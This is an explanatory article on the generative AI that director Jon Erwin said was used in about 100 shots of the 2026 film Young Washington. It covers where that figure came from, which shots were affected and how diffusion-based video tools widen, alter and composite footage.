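# The use of AI in the film Young Washington (2026)

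## What is Young Washington, and what was reported about its use of AI?

*Young Washington* is a 2026 American historical drama, directed by Jon Erwin, about George Washington's early military career. It is set between 1753 and 1755, two decades before the American Revolution, when Washington was a young Virginia officer and Britain and France were fighting over the interior of North America. Angel Studios released the film in US cinemas on 3 July 2026, the day before the country's 250th anniversary. Around the time of the release, Erwin said that about 100 of the film's shots involved generative AI, which is software that learns patterns from many examples and uses them to produce new images, video, sound or text.

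William Franklyn-Miller plays Washington. The British Army refuses him a commission because he is a colonial, so he takes a post in the Virginia militia from the lieutenant governor, Robert Dinwiddie (Ben Kingsley). He sets off to tell the French to leave the Ohio Country and nearly dies in the freezing Allegheny River on the way. In 1754 a French officer dies in a skirmish that goes wrong, and the French force Washington to surrender at Fort Necessity. The film ends in 1755 with the ambush of a British army under General Edward Braddock (Andy Serkis), where Washington rallies the survivors. Kelsey Grammer plays the landowner Thomas Fairfax, and Mary-Louise Parker plays Washington's mother. The Washington Examiner's *At last, a George Washington movie* (2026) said that nobody had ever made a major film about the first president. Erwin was interested in how the legend began. Gordoni's *Why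 YOUNG WASHINGTON Director Had to Tell America’s Founder’s Story* quotes him asking, "Where was he forged?"

The main production company was Wonder Project, which makes films and series for what it calls the faith and values audience. Erwin is its chief creative officer. 2521 Entertainment and 10 Ton Productions were partners, and Angel distributed the film. Angel's paying members vote on which films and series it takes up, and the company put their number at 2.6 million in its statement on the opening weekend, *America Has a New Favorite* (2026). Tickets were already available when Angel and Wonder Project announced the film on 2 July 2025, a year before its release, according to Patheos' *Angel Studios, Wonder Project Announce ‘Young Washington’* (2025). TheWrap's *Angel Studios & Wonder Project Set ‘Young Washington’ Presidential Biopic for 2026* noted that the companies had not announced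 a cast at that point.

Filming began in Ireland in late August 2025. The film premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 13 June 2026 and opened in wide release in July, in about 2,700 theatres in the United States and Canada.

The film was shot in Ireland, so the production had to depict a winter river, frontier forts, colonial Virginia and armies in the American woods without going to America. According to *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director* (D'Silva, 2026), Erwin told the film-industry magazine *Variety* that AI tools made the river scene safer and more affordable, adding, "that way we didn't have to leave Ireland".

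### Shots, visual effects and generative AI

A shot is one continuous piece of film between two cuts. If two characters argue and the picture jumps from one face to the other and back, the audience has seen three shots, even if the crew filmed each actor in a single long take. A shot can last less than a second or several minutes, so a count of shots gives only a rough idea of screen time.

Post-production is the editing, sound, music, colour and visual effects work done after filming. Visual effects, or VFX, are images made or altered after filming by any method. The term doesn't cover what a crew does in front of the camera. For the river scene, D'Silva writes, the crew built a 50-foot pool and added ice props. This was ordinary set-building, and the visual effects began when somebody altered the footage of the pool.

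Film-makers have used computers for such changes for decades. To add a British soldier to a filmed field by the older method, an artist builds a three-dimensional model of the soldier in software, paints the cloth and skin, gives the figure a skeleton so that it can move, and places artificial lights to match the sun on the day of filming. The computer then calculates what a camera at a chosen spot would see. Finally, another artist lays the soldier over the filmed field, a step called compositing, which combines several picture layers into one shot. This takes time and many skilled people, but the model has parts that can be changed separately. If a historian objects to the buttons, an artist can change them and run the calculation again without altering the rest of the soldier.

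Generative AI can produce images of the soldier without anyone having to build him. A developer has already trained a model on a very large number of pictures or videos, and the model can produce new pictures that follow the same patterns. The artist gives it a written description, a reference image or existing footage, and it returns frames that look finished. On *Young Washington*, for instance, Erwin filmed two employees in street clothes and used AI to turn them into British soldiers.

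This speed comes with less control. An artist can't edit the buttons in a generated image as separate objects, so changing them means painting over them or asking the model for another version, which may also alter the hat. The errors are also different. A model reproduces what soldiers tend to look like across its training examples, which mix centuries, armies and costume dramas, so it can produce a sharp, well-lit picture of a man holding a gun from a later period.

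"AI" includes more than generative AI, and films used other kinds first. Film Stories' *20 films that have used Artificial Intelligence, and how* distinguishes the generative AI that Marvel used to make the opening titles of its 2023 series *Secret Invasion* from the different form of AI used in several shots of *Shang-Chi* two years earlier. A program that has learned to trace an actor's outline through every frame is one example of non-generative AI. It gives the artist an outline to work with and doesn't change the photographed image.

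Filmmakers can also use generative AI before post-production and for work other than images. Duke University, writing about AI in film post-production, mentions translating and dubbing alongside visual effects. Erwin runs Innovative Dreams, a production services company. IBC, a broadcasting trade organisation, describes the company's method as one that uses generative AI at every stage, from early concepts and rough previews of scenes through filming and into post-production. The figure of 100 shots covers only finished shots, so it would not include any use of AI on *Young Washington* to sketch a set or plan a battle.

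Erwin's use of the term "VFX" has caused confusion. In the broad sense above, a shot that generative AI has altered is a visual effects shot, but Erwin uses "VFX" only for the older methods. TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2* reports that he compared the cost of AI shots in his television series *House of David* with that of "traditional VFX methods". He made the same distinction about *Young Washington*, where D'Silva reports him saying that he also relied on classic VFX and that some users had misunderstood which images came from AI and which from VFX. He meant that people were blaming AI for older kinds of computer effect. The 100 shots are therefore probably only the ones where he says AI played a part, not all the effects shots in the film.

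### Where the figure of 100 shots came from

People suspected that the film used AI weeks before anyone gave a figure for how much. Tan (2026), in *George Washington Biopic Slammed for Reportedly Using AI by Viewers and Critics*, traces the complaint to 11 June, two days before the premiere. Alexander Burns, who describes himself as a historian of the Continental Army, had watched clips of the Fort Necessity battle on Facebook and posted on X that he was "pretty sure" they used AI. He pointed to the lighting, the movement, a left-handed musket, and a bearded man whose gun had a percussion cap, a firing device from the following century. Generative models make mistakes like these, but a careless prop choice or a mirrored frame could also explain them, so on their own they are weak evidence of AI use.

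Better evidence emerged on 23 June. The cinema chain AMC had shown the film to audiences who bought tickets without knowing the title, and one viewer posted a picture of the end credits. According to Tan, the credits listed one AI producer, four AI artists and one person under "AI Utility". Tan called the screenshot "alleged" and gave no count of the shots made with AI. Some critics were still guessing on the eve of release. Awards Radar (2026) complained on 2 July of battle scenes marred by "what sure seems like" generative AI.

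Erwin then gave an interview to *Variety*. D'Silva's report of it, published on 3 July, gives a figure of about 100 shots. D'Silva paraphrases Erwin, whose exact words may have differed slightly, but clearly attributes the figure to him ("According to him") and presents it as approximate. Erwin also described his AI staff as five artists and a producer (D'Silva's text has "five AI articles", an obvious slip). This matches the credits if the "AI Utility" person is the fifth artist, which gives some outside support for the size of the team.

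The number of shots has no such support. D'Silva cites no shot list and no count by anyone but the director, and Angel did not mention AI in its statement on the opening weekend. Erwin was in a position to know, but he also had conflicting interests. Luma AI, which makes video-generation software, names him as chief executive of Innovative Dreams, a company that IBC says Luma and Wonder Project launched with backing from Amazon's cloud business. Of the three tools he named to *Variety*, one was Luma's, one was Amazon's Project Nara, and the third was Magnific. He had a reason to make AI's part in the film sound substantial, because he was selling AI film-making, and a reason to make it sound modest, because the film was under attack for using AI. It is hard to say which reason was stronger, so "about 100" is best read as an informed estimate by someone with a stake in it.

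The number grew slightly as other people repeated it. On 2 July, the film blog World of Reel wrote that "roughly 100 shots were augmented with AI". The next day, Piwoński (2026) wrote in *AI coraz śmielej wkracza do Hollywood* (roughly, "AI moves ever more boldly into Hollywood"), on the Polish games and entertainment site gram.pl, that the film-makers had revealed using generative AI in *over* 100 shots. Piwoński mentions the *Variety* interview but gives World of Reel as the source, and the link at the foot of the article includes the words "roughly 100". The article doesn't explain the change. Later, the newsletter 100catholicmovies, whose writer saw the film on 4 July, also gave the number as "over 100", citing *Variety* in a footnote.

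The director's estimate is "about 100", so the true count could well be 104 or 110, but it could equally be 93. Two retellings say "over 100", which turns a round estimate into a minimum, and neither gives a reason for the change. Unless the production publishes a count, "about 100, according to the director" is the most anyone can responsibly say.

Piwoński also writes that the film might prove to be one of the first widely distributed films in which AI played so large a role. D'Silva's account of the interview does not include this claim. Piwoński makes the claim conditional on the film meeting a forecast of about $20 million for its opening weekend. Ticket sales might show that audiences will pay for such a film, but they do not affect how many such films came before it. Testing the claim would require a comparison with earlier films, which Piwoński does not make.

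The change of verb distorted the story more than the extra "over" did. World of Reel used "augmented" and D'Silva used "enhanced", which both imply that there was filmed footage to begin with. 100catholicmovies said the shots "were made using generative AI", which a reader could easily take to mean that a computer produced 100 shots from nothing. Some of them may have started that way, since D'Silva says that the work included AI-generated shots, but in the river scene the actors, the raft and the water were all filmed. An AI-augmented shot is any shot in which generative AI made or changed some or all of the picture, so the figure of 100 does not distinguish between adding a flash to the mouth of a cannon and generating a landscape that was never filmed.

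## Which shots used AI, and what in them was filmed?

Erwin and people who have seen the film have described five uses of generative AI in *Young Washington*. It widened an icy river, made prop cannons appear to fire, turned two employees into British soldiers, extended sets and landscapes, and produced establishing shots, the wide views that show where a scene takes place. The evidence for these uses is uneven. Erwin described the river in his own words to *Variety*, while the accounts of the cannons, soldiers and sets come from other people's summaries of his remarks. The main source for the establishing shots is the critic Gottesman, who complained in *Angel's George Washington Movie Is Boring* of heavy AI use in those shots and in the battle scenes.

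| Use of AI | What the camera recorded | What AI added or changed | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy river | Actors, a raft, ice props and water in a 50-foot pool | The wide river around them | Erwin, quoted by D'Silva |
| Cannons | Prop cannons | The firing | Summaries of the *Variety* interview |
| British soldiers | Two employees in street clothes | Uniforms and surroundings, possibly horses | D'Silva; Piwoński |
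| Sets and landscapes | Real land and whatever the crew had built | More land, period scenery, different surroundings | Piwoński |
| Establishing shots | Unknown, possibly nothing | Some or all of the view | Gottesman |

### The icy river

In the story, Washington and his guide, Christopher Gist, fall from a makeshift raft into the Allegheny, a river several hundred feet wide. The crew filmed this in a pool slightly longer than a city bus. Erwin told *Variety* that the water "wasn't cold" and that "we just mapped it to a much larger area". According to D'Silva, Erwin didn't use stunt doubles for dangerous scenes, so the people in the water are the actors.

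"Mapped" could mean two things. The artists may have kept the filmed image of the actors and added a river beyond the edges of the pool. Or they may have had a model redraw the whole frame using the footage as a guide. The faces and nearby water would then also be new images, closely based on the filmed ones. Piwoński writes that AI turned the pool into a vast, ice-covered river and preserved all the performances. That fits either method, because an actor's movements and expressions can be preserved even if software redraws the actor. The actors did perform the scene, but some of the images of them on screen may not have come from the camera.

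The balance of filmed and AI-generated material must also vary from shot to shot. In a close shot of a man's face in the water, the pool fills the rest of the frame, so the shot may need no AI. In a wide shot, the man takes up a small part of the picture, and nearly everything else has to come from somewhere other than the pool. Nobody has said how many shots the scene contains or how many of them the AI artists worked on.

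Gottesman also describes Washington and a companion striding across the icy river while Washington proclaims a miracle. The accounts of the pool don't cover this action. Actors can do it on a dry floor covered in fake ice, so the crew may have filmed it outside the pool. It is not on record whether AI also made the river around them in that footage.

The actors were safe mostly because they were filmed in a pool instead of a freezing river, though Erwin credited AI. Crews have filmed dangerous water scenes in tanks for decades, using older visual effects to hide the edges. Generative AI made a very small pool look like a very large river. It is best compared with older effects applied to the same pool footage, and the actors would be equally safe with either.

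### Cannons and soldiers

The cannon shots probably used AI the least. The production had physical cannons, and AI made them appear to fire. The cannons, the men around them and the field could all have been filmed, with only the flash and smoke added.

For the soldiers, much less of the finished picture was filmed. D'Silva's wording could mean that the two employees eventually put on real uniforms, but Piwoński says more clearly that the costumes, surroundings and historical setting all changed in post-production. This looks like video-to-video generation, in which a model alters existing footage while keeping chosen parts of its motion or layout.

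Piwoński puts the soldiers on horseback, but D'Silva doesn't mention any animals. If Piwoński is right, the two employees may have ridden real horses or sat on something that stood in for a horse, or the model may have generated the riding too. Footage of real riding would have contributed more, because a rider's body moves with the horse, and a person walking across a car park gives a model very little of that movement to copy. Neither Piwoński nor D'Silva says whether the faces in the finished shot belong to the employees. At a minimum, the footage seems to have supplied two people and some of their movements, while the setting and their coats were generated.

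### Sets, landscapes and establishing shots

According to Piwoński, the AI artists also extended landscapes, added period scenery and changed surroundings after filming. Visual effects departments often do this kind of work. For example, a crew might build the stretch of fort wall that the actors stand beside, and artists would then extend it. The camera records the actors and whatever they touch, while the added material is usually further away, where small mistakes are harder to see. Piwoński doesn't name any particular fort, street or field, so it isn't possible to tell where the real set ends in a given scene.

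Establishing shots are the most likely to contain nothing filmed, because they often have no actor close enough to give a performance. D'Silva mentions "AI-generated shots", but she may mean any shot that used AI, so her phrase doesn't prove that some were made without footage.

Gottesman doesn't establish which shots used AI. He read the end credits, which confirm that AI artists worked on the film but don't link them to particular scenes. Otherwise, he seems to have judged by eye. A wide view of a colonial town can look artificial because AI generated it, or because an artist modeled it in 3D and had too little time to finish it. Erwin has an interest in saying that viewers confuse the two, but it is plainly possible. AI probably made or altered some of the establishing shots, but an outsider can't identify any of them with confidence.

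It is also unclear where the real landscapes were filmed. Angel Studios (2025) announced at the start of production that principal photography would take place in Ireland and Virginia. Erwin's remark about not having to leave Ireland has encouraged the idea that the crew filmed everything there. The plan may have changed, but Erwin was talking about the river scene, so a crew may still have filmed something else in Virginia. If so, some of the wide views could have real American footage as their plate, the camera footage used as the base for a visual effect.

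Gottesman thought that AI illustrated many of the battle scenes. The summaries of Erwin's interview identify only one piece of battle imagery, the cannon fire, and the two soldiers may or may not belong to a battle. The public accounts also don't say whether the film's armies were filmed extras with generated flashes added, entirely generated men, or something in between.

### Erwin's rule for using AI

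Erwin's rule is to "do everything you can for real, everything you possibly can", and then use the tools to "give you a bigger canvas", as he told *Variety* in remarks quoted by D'Silva. He added that the tools work best when they amplify film-making and don't replace its "fundamental aspects".

The river scene fits the rule well. The audience is watching the actors struggle in water, which the crew filmed, and there was a good reason not to film the rest. The cannons fit fairly well too, since few people would call a muzzle flash a fundamental aspect of film-making, although the production could possibly have fired blank charges, as historical re-enactors do with guns like these.

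The soldiers are much harder to reconcile with the rule. Costumes are basic to historical drama, and a film with a British army in it must have had some red coats. The best defence is probably timing. If the editors found a gap after the shoot had ended, when the extras and horses were gone, the production might have had only two employees and a camera to film anything "for real". That would be a sensible solution, but it would stretch the rule a long way, because almost any shot becomes impractical to film once the cast and crew have left.

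A fully generated establishing shot fits the rule least well, since it has no footage to extend. Erwin still has a reasonable answer for a vanished fort, because a generated view of it replaces a painting or a computer model more than it replaces photography. Film-makers have used matte paintings, painted views that stand in for places they can't film, for about a century. The answer is weaker for a forest or a river valley, which a crew could have filmed.

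The known cases better fit a narrower rule, which is to film the performances and generate whatever is useful around them. Erwin said almost the same in Luma's (2026) announcement of his company Innovative Dreams, where he spoke of "preserving the brilliance of actors' performances". The river scene does preserve them, and a fully generated landscape also fits the rule because it contains no performance. The two soldiers are a borderline case because their movements came from people, but not from actors whom the production had cast and dressed for the part. If the battles include fighters not based on a filmed person, even the narrower rule would need an exception for figures far enough from the camera.

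### Who did the work, and with which tools

Two viewers' reports of the end credits differ on the number of AI artists. The June screenshot that Tan describes showed four. Gottesman saw the film about three weeks after it opened and counted five, along with the AI producer and the "AI utility" credit. The production may have added a name before the release, or the screenshot may have missed one. Gottesman's count fits Erwin's figure of five better because it doesn't require counting the utility worker as an artist.

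The credits list seven people in AI roles but don't show how they divided the work. On a film crew, a utility worker is usually a general assistant to a department, and the AI utility credit may mean something similar. More than seven people probably worked on the AI shots, because someone still has to combine a generated background with filmed actors and match the colour and grain, and a visual effects artist without "AI" in their job title could do that.

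The team seems to have worked mainly after filming, so the actors in the Irish pool presumably had to imagine most of the river. Erwin's company now promotes a different method, in which actors on a stage can see the digital surroundings change as they perform. Luma names *The Old Stories: Moses*, a television special with Ben Kingsley, as the first project to use it.

The three platforms that Erwin named do different jobs, and none of the names is enough to identify the model behind a shot.

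D'Silva reports that Erwin said only "Luma", which could mean any of the company's products. By April 2026 Luma's video models included Ray3 and a later version, Ray3.14, which produces pictures at 1080p, with roughly a quarter as many pixels as a 4K cinema picture. Luma also sells image models and what it calls agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of creative tasks across text, images, video and sound.

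It is harder to tell what "Magnific" refers to, because the name changed its meaning while the film was in post-production. It used to belong to an AI upscaler, a program that enlarges an image and fills in plausible fine detail. On 28 April 2026, the Spanish company Freepik brought its image, video and voice tools, including the upscaler, together under that name, according to Magnific's website. The Next Web's *Freepik rebrands as Magnific* describes the same merger of products. The company's announcement adds that Magnific covers 3D work and includes more than 250 million stock assets, which are ready-made material for customers' projects.

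The film premiered less than seven weeks after the change. For most of the time the artists could have been working on it, "Magnific" meant the upscaler, so they may have used it to enlarge pictures that another model had generated. The size of Luma's frames would make that a natural use, but this is a guess. If an artist only sharpened a shot with an AI upscaler, the software would have generated some of the detail on the screen, and the shot would technically qualify as AI-augmented although nobody had changed anything in the scene. Erwin hasn't said whether his count includes such shots.

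Project Nara is a shared workspace that Amazon MGM Studios built for film and television production. According to TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators' Fund*, teams can use it to generate video, edit, leave comments and track progress. It connects to software that effects artists already use, such as Maya for three-dimensional models and Nuke for compositing. Nara sends each task to the AI model that suits it best, choosing among other companies' video models and a set that Amazon MGM trained on its own films and series. Two shots that passed through Nara could therefore have come from different models.

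Neither Amazon nor the production has publicly explained how the film got access to Nara. According to TV Technology, only Amazon MGM Studios and creators chosen for its fund can use the platform. The fund's first three projects are all animated series, and Angel, not Amazon, distributed *Young Washington*. The access most likely came through Erwin's other work, since his company makes programmes with Amazon MGM and has the backing of Amazon's cloud business.

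The production has not published a list of the AI-augmented shots, their total screen time or which model the artists used for each. The AI producer and the artists could say which parts of a frame they generated, and the cinematographer, Kristopher Kimlin, could say what the camera filmed.

Much of this information probably exists already. To manage their work, visual effects departments normally keep a list of their shots, with the original footage and each version of the result. Amazon also advertises that Nara has "complete provenance tracking", a record of where the material in a picture came from. If this works as advertised, anyone with access to the project could check whether a real horse was filmed for the soldiers' shot.

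## How do generative tools make or change a film shot?

Most video generators make pictures by removing noise. During training, software mixes random values into real videos, and a neural network learns to predict how to remove them. To make a new clip, the software starts with only random values and uses the network to gradually turn them into a video. These generators are called diffusion models, and many recent ones use a variant called flow matching. The models used for the shots in *Young Washington* are unknown, so most of the details below come from models whose developers have published their methods.

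### From noise to a finished clip

The chipmaker NVIDIA describes one such model, Cosmos-Predict2.5, in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025). NVIDIA built it for training robots and self-driving cars, but film tools work on the same principles. The model makes clips of 93 frames, about 5.8 seconds, at 1,280 by 704 pixels. Processing a clip's almost 84 million pixels directly would be very slow, so a separate program called an encoder first compresses the video into a smaller code.

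The encoder shrinks the height and width by a factor of eight each. It also compresses time by encoding the first frame alone and each later group of four frames together, so 93 frames become 24. Each position in the code stands for a small block of the picture over a fraction of a second, and holds several numbers that capture its colour, texture and movement. Other models compress more heavily. *FrameForge* (2026) uses HunyuanVideo 1.5, whose encoder turns a block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames into 32 numbers, down from 3,072 (three colour values per pixel). At the end, a decoder turns the code back into frames, though some fine detail is lost.

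For each training example, the software mixes the code of a real clip with noise according to this rule:

$$x_t = (1 - t)x_0 + t\varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the code of the clean clip. The Greek letter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the noise, a set of random numbers of the same size, mostly close to zero. The number $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the amount of noise, and $x_t$ is the resulting mixture. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and usually a written description of the clip. Its training target is

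$$\varepsilon - x_0$$

which is the change that would carry the clean clip all the way to pure noise. Training adjusts the network to make the average squared difference between its prediction and this target as small as possible.

The rule applies to each number in the code separately. For example, one number might have a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4.

| $t$ | Part from the clip, $(1-t)x_0$ | Part from the noise, $t\varepsilon$ | Mixture, $x_t$ |
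|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The target is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2 for every value of $t$. With a perfect prediction, the software would remove the noise in one step. Starting from −0.1 at $t$ = 0.75, it would subtract 0.75 × −1.2 and get back to 0.8.

Real predictions are not that good, because many different videos could have produced the same noisy mixture. The network's best guess is roughly an average of them, which is blurry. The software therefore moves only part of the way towards a clean clip, runs the network on the result, and repeats. As the picture becomes clearer, fewer videos fit it, so the predictions get sharper. *Code Plans, Diffusion Renders* (2026) gives the same mixing rule and target, and *UniView* (2026), a system for showing a scene from new camera positions, also works backward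 from noise at $t$ = 1 to a clean clip at $t$ = 0. The number of steps needed has fallen. NVIDIA trained a faster version of its smaller model that needs only four, and its overall score on a text-to-video test fell only from 0.768 to 0.764.

An artist can guide this process with a written prompt, an image or a few frames of footage. A language model turns the prompt into numbers that the network uses at every step. Cosmos puts a supplied image or footage at the start of the clip and generates the frames that follow. In one stage of training, NVIDIA gave the model one or five real frames and had it generate the remaining 92 or 88. A film-maker can therefore settle on a still picture of a river before asking for any movement.

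### Starting from filmed footage

Video-to-video generation can use the same network but start from existing footage. The software encodes the footage, adds a limited amount of noise, and then removes noise. In the example above, with a start at $t$ = 0.25, the source contributes 0.6 and the noise −0.1, so much of the original survives. With a start at $t$ = 0.75, the source contributes only 0.2 and the noise −0.3, so the new clip may keep little more than the broad layout.

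*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method for still images, using rough coloured strokes as one kind of source. In its experiments, more noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the strokes. Starting points between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable sources, and a user could find a good setting by repeatedly asking for a more faithful or more realistic result. The paper's main formula added noise without fading the source, so those settings don't transfer exactly to the rule above.

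Large shapes stay visible under more noise than small ones, because random errors tend to cancel out over a large area. A moderate amount of noise might hide the weave of a jacket but leave the man's outline. In a shot like the one of the two employees who became British soldiers, enough noise to turn a modern jacket into a long red coat would probably also destroy the wearer's face.

Newer tools can use measurements taken from footage without copying its appearance. *VACE* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Alibaba that accepts depth, which records how far away each part of the scene is; pose, a kind of moving stick figure; and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. An artist could extract the employees' poses and generate two soldiers who move the same way, without showing the model the employees' clothes. The team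 on *Young Washington* may have used this method or simply described the change in words. *SkyReels-V4* (2026) shows written instructions that change the style of a man's shirt or replace the background behind the people in a video.

### Masks, wider frames and upscaling

A mask is a map of which parts of each frame the software may change. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the mask marks each pixel with a 1 to change it or a 0 to keep it. The mask has to follow anything that moves, so an artist who wants to keep an actor needs the actor's outline in every frame. Tracing these outlines is called rotoscoping, and artists did it by hand for decades. In *AI & the Film Industry* (2026), Hannan notes that *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022) used software from the AI company Runway to automate the job. In *Unearthing Notable Nuggets of the AI Gold Rush* (2026), written for the Visual Effects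 Society's magazine, Hogg profiles Batch, a company that now offers depth maps and AI rotoscoping of people for a whole film. Its software processes all the frames together so that depth values don't jump from one frame to the next.

Masks also let software extend a picture beyond its original frame, a technique called outpainting. *LongSCOP* (2026) describes a simple way to do this with Jiang and colleagues' model. The software puts the original footage inside a larger frame with black borders, marks the borders for change, and generates new material to fill them. For longer videos, it works in chunks and gives the model finished frames from earlier chunks as references.

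*FreeCHROMA* (2026) takes footage of an actor and one to three reference images of a setting, which don't need to match the camera angle. It generates a moving background and adjusts the light on the actor in the same process. With older green-screen methods, filmmakers need a suitable background plate and have to match the lighting separately.

A keep mask doesn't always preserve the original pixels exactly. The method in *Unified Long Video Inpainting and Outpainting via Overlapping High-Order Co-Denoising* (2025) doesn't lock them at each step, because repeated overwriting can leave hard edges. Instead, its training penalises changes to the area outside the mask. Even in a stricter system, the kept part may lose some detail as it passes through the encoder and decoder. A film-maker who wants an actor's real face on screen is safer putting the original footage back on top afterwards.

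Upscaling makes a generated picture large enough for a cinema. Going from 1080p to 4K, the software must add roughly three new pixels for each original one. Ordinary enlargement calculates these from neighbouring pixels, which produces a soft picture. A generative upscaler adds detail that resembles its training examples, such as ripples on water or pores on skin. Invented detail matters more on faces than on water because it can alter an actor's appearance. It also has to move correctly from frame to frame, or the surface will seem to crawl.

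### A reconstruction of the river shot

The production has not published how it turned its small pool into a wide river, so this account is a reconstruction based on the tools described above and on what Erwin has said about his work. According to the *Variety* interview, which Hiru News reprinted, the crew filmed close-ups of the actors in the pool, and AI helped generate the wider shots. The example used here is a wide view of two men clinging to a raft in the middle of an icy river.

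The work starts with the plate filmed in the pool. Keeping the camera still makes the later work easier, because the new surroundings don't have to shift to match its movement. The order of work also affects the lighting. On *MythOS*, a surreal film that combined actors with AI, the team made the AI backgrounds before filming so that the crew could light the actors to match, according to Adobe's *Sundance Dispatch* (2026). If the pool came first on *Young Washington*, the artists would have had to match the river to the light on the actors.

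An artist then makes a mask to protect the men and the raft. The mask also has to protect the water close to them, because splashes and reflections are hard to recreate convincingly. The join between real and generated water would be least obvious along something irregular, such as a line of floating ice.

Next, the artist places the plate within a larger frame and generates the rest from a written prompt and reference images. Stills from the pool would be useful references. A 2026 guide by invideo, a company that sells video-generation tools, describes a production that used stills from a six-by-six-foot pool to fix the colour and light of a generated ocean.

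Filmmakers rarely use the first result. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* reports that the makers of *Hell Grind*, an AI-generated film, ran 16,181 video generations to get 253 final shots, about 64 for each. Their prompts were often around 3,000 words long. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) reports that the director of the AI short *Catacombs* needed 3,229 generations and 242 hours. These films are only a rough guide because they had little or no camera footage to build on. The river scene has real actors, which removes one large source of errors, but the generated imagery also has to match them. A reasonable guess is that one difficult wide shot would take dozens of attempts.

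The AI producer and then the director probably choose among the candidate clips. Even a beautiful river is unusable if the current runs one way around the raft and the other way beyond it, or if the far bank doesn't match the shots before and after. An artist then upscales the chosen clip to the size the film needs.

Compositing then puts the original actors back. For each pixel, the software calculates

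$$C = \alpha P + (1 - \alpha)G$$

where $P$ is the pixel from the plate, $G$ is the generated pixel, and $C$ is the result. The number $\alpha$ (alpha) is 1 where the plate should show, 0 where the generated river should show, and somewhere in between along soft edges such as wet hair. With $P$ = 0.6, $G$ = 0.2 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the result is 0.4.

The layers still won't look as though one camera filmed them, so an artist adjusts the river's brightness and colour and adds the same film grain and blur as the plate. *GenCompositor* (2025) describes how automatic tools for this job paste in the new element frame by frame and change its red, green and blue values to suit the background. Finally, the team watches the shot in sequence on a large screen and sends it back if the join is visible.

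Erwin has used chains like this before. For the first season of his series *House of David*, his team combined five AI tools, including Magnific and the video generators Runway and Kling, with established programs such as Nuke and Photoshop, according to the entertainment site mxdwn. For the second season, the crew filmed the main actors in the foreground and used AI to fill in their surroundings. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Leans Hard into AI for Biblical Epic ‘House of David’* says this sometimes took as many as fifteen programs. The Miami Herald reports a total of 30 tools, old and new, for that season.

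If the men are only specks in the water, artists could also plausibly make the widest views by generating the men along with the river. The makers of *MythOS* generated their wide shots completely, including the people. With the actors' consent, they built a set of reference pictures of each person from different angles. Erwin has said nothing that rules this out for a distant view of the Allegheny.

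Tran, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hybrid Cinematography* that nothing in a finished video separates what the camera recorded from what the model invented. They built a tool that estimates, before generation, what a new camera view would require the model to invent. The model may have to fill gaps because the footage never showed a surface from a suitable angle, showed it in too little detail, or missed what an actor was doing at that moment.

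By these tests, a pool shot is well suited to widening. The actors become smaller in the frame, so the plate has more detail of them than the new shot needs. The plate doesn't show the far bank, but a film-maker can accept any convincing one. Moving the camera to show an actor's hidden side would be much riskier, because the model would have to generate part of the performance. Tran and colleagues tried their tool with seven experienced film-makers. They felt less pressure to get a perfect take, but had to weigh the camera move they wanted against the authenticity of the recorded performance.

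### The conventional route

A visual effects team using older methods could start from the same plate and finish with the same compositing step, but the work in between would be different. *VFXMaster* (2025) lists the usual stages as modelling, rigging (giving a figure movable joints), animation, rendering and compositing. For the river, artists would first model the banks, trees and blocks of ice, and work out the real camera's position so that a virtual camera could match it.

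Then they would simulate the water. The software divides it into small cells or particles and calculates, many times a second, how gravity, pressure and nearby objects push each one. The ice has to float, collide and disturb the surface. Rendering calculates how light would bounce off and pass through the scene before reaching the virtual camera. *FlexComposer* (2026) notes that errors build up across such stages, and that professional compositing also needs a lot of manual, frame-by-frame masking.

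Artists who build a river as a 3D model can adjust one part without rebuilding the rest, or film the same stretch from the other bank. A generative model doesn't have a 3D river to adjust unless somebody builds one to guide it. Conventional tools can also create large crowds. For those in *Young Washington*, Erwin told *Variety* that his team filmed real extras and copied them into the wide shots by traditional methods.

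Erwin prefers the look of AI water. In an interview that Runway published about *House of David*, he said that AI tools handle water, rain, smoke and wind "far better than any other VFX tool I've ever used". Runway was promoting its own product, but his judgement is believable when it comes to appearance. The model has learned from footage of real water, including foam and glitter that a small team may not have time to simulate well, but the water it generates may still move incorrectly.

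### Why generated shots go wrong

Generated water can move incorrectly because the model doesn't calculate forces. It produces movement that resembles its training clips, so a block of ice can drift against the current even when every frame looks right. In *A Misleading Gallery of Fluid Motion by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Kashefi asked earlier tools, including Midjourney and Runway, for well-known patterns of flowing liquid and air. The resulting pictures could be convincing but scientifically misleading. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) traces such errors partly to attention, the mechanism by which a network relates each part of a video to the others. If the network relates the ice poorly to the water around it, the two can move independently.

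Better training data and feedback can improve motion in generated video. NVIDIA added a set of clips chosen to show physical events such as flowing water and shattering glass. It then trained the smaller Cosmos model further, using a second AI model to score its videos. In one comparison, the motion quality score rose from −0.46 to −0.18 (higher is better). Training against a scoring model is expected to raise its scores, but human voters also preferred the newer videos on average. Motion can still be physically incorrect even when it looks smooth and pleasing.

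Flicker is a different fault, in which the brightness or texture of a surface changes from frame to frame although nothing in the scene has changed. Tools that treat each frame separately are especially prone to it, and current models reduce it by processing the frames of a clip together. Sudden jumps can still remain. NVIDIA saw unnatural transitions in its early results and suspected that the network had trained on too few very noisy examples. Generation starts from heavy noise, and the network sets the general layout and movement at that stage, so poor performance there can affect the whole clip. NVIDIA changed the training so that 5% of examples came from the noisiest 2% of the noise range, and reports that this significantly reduced the jumps.

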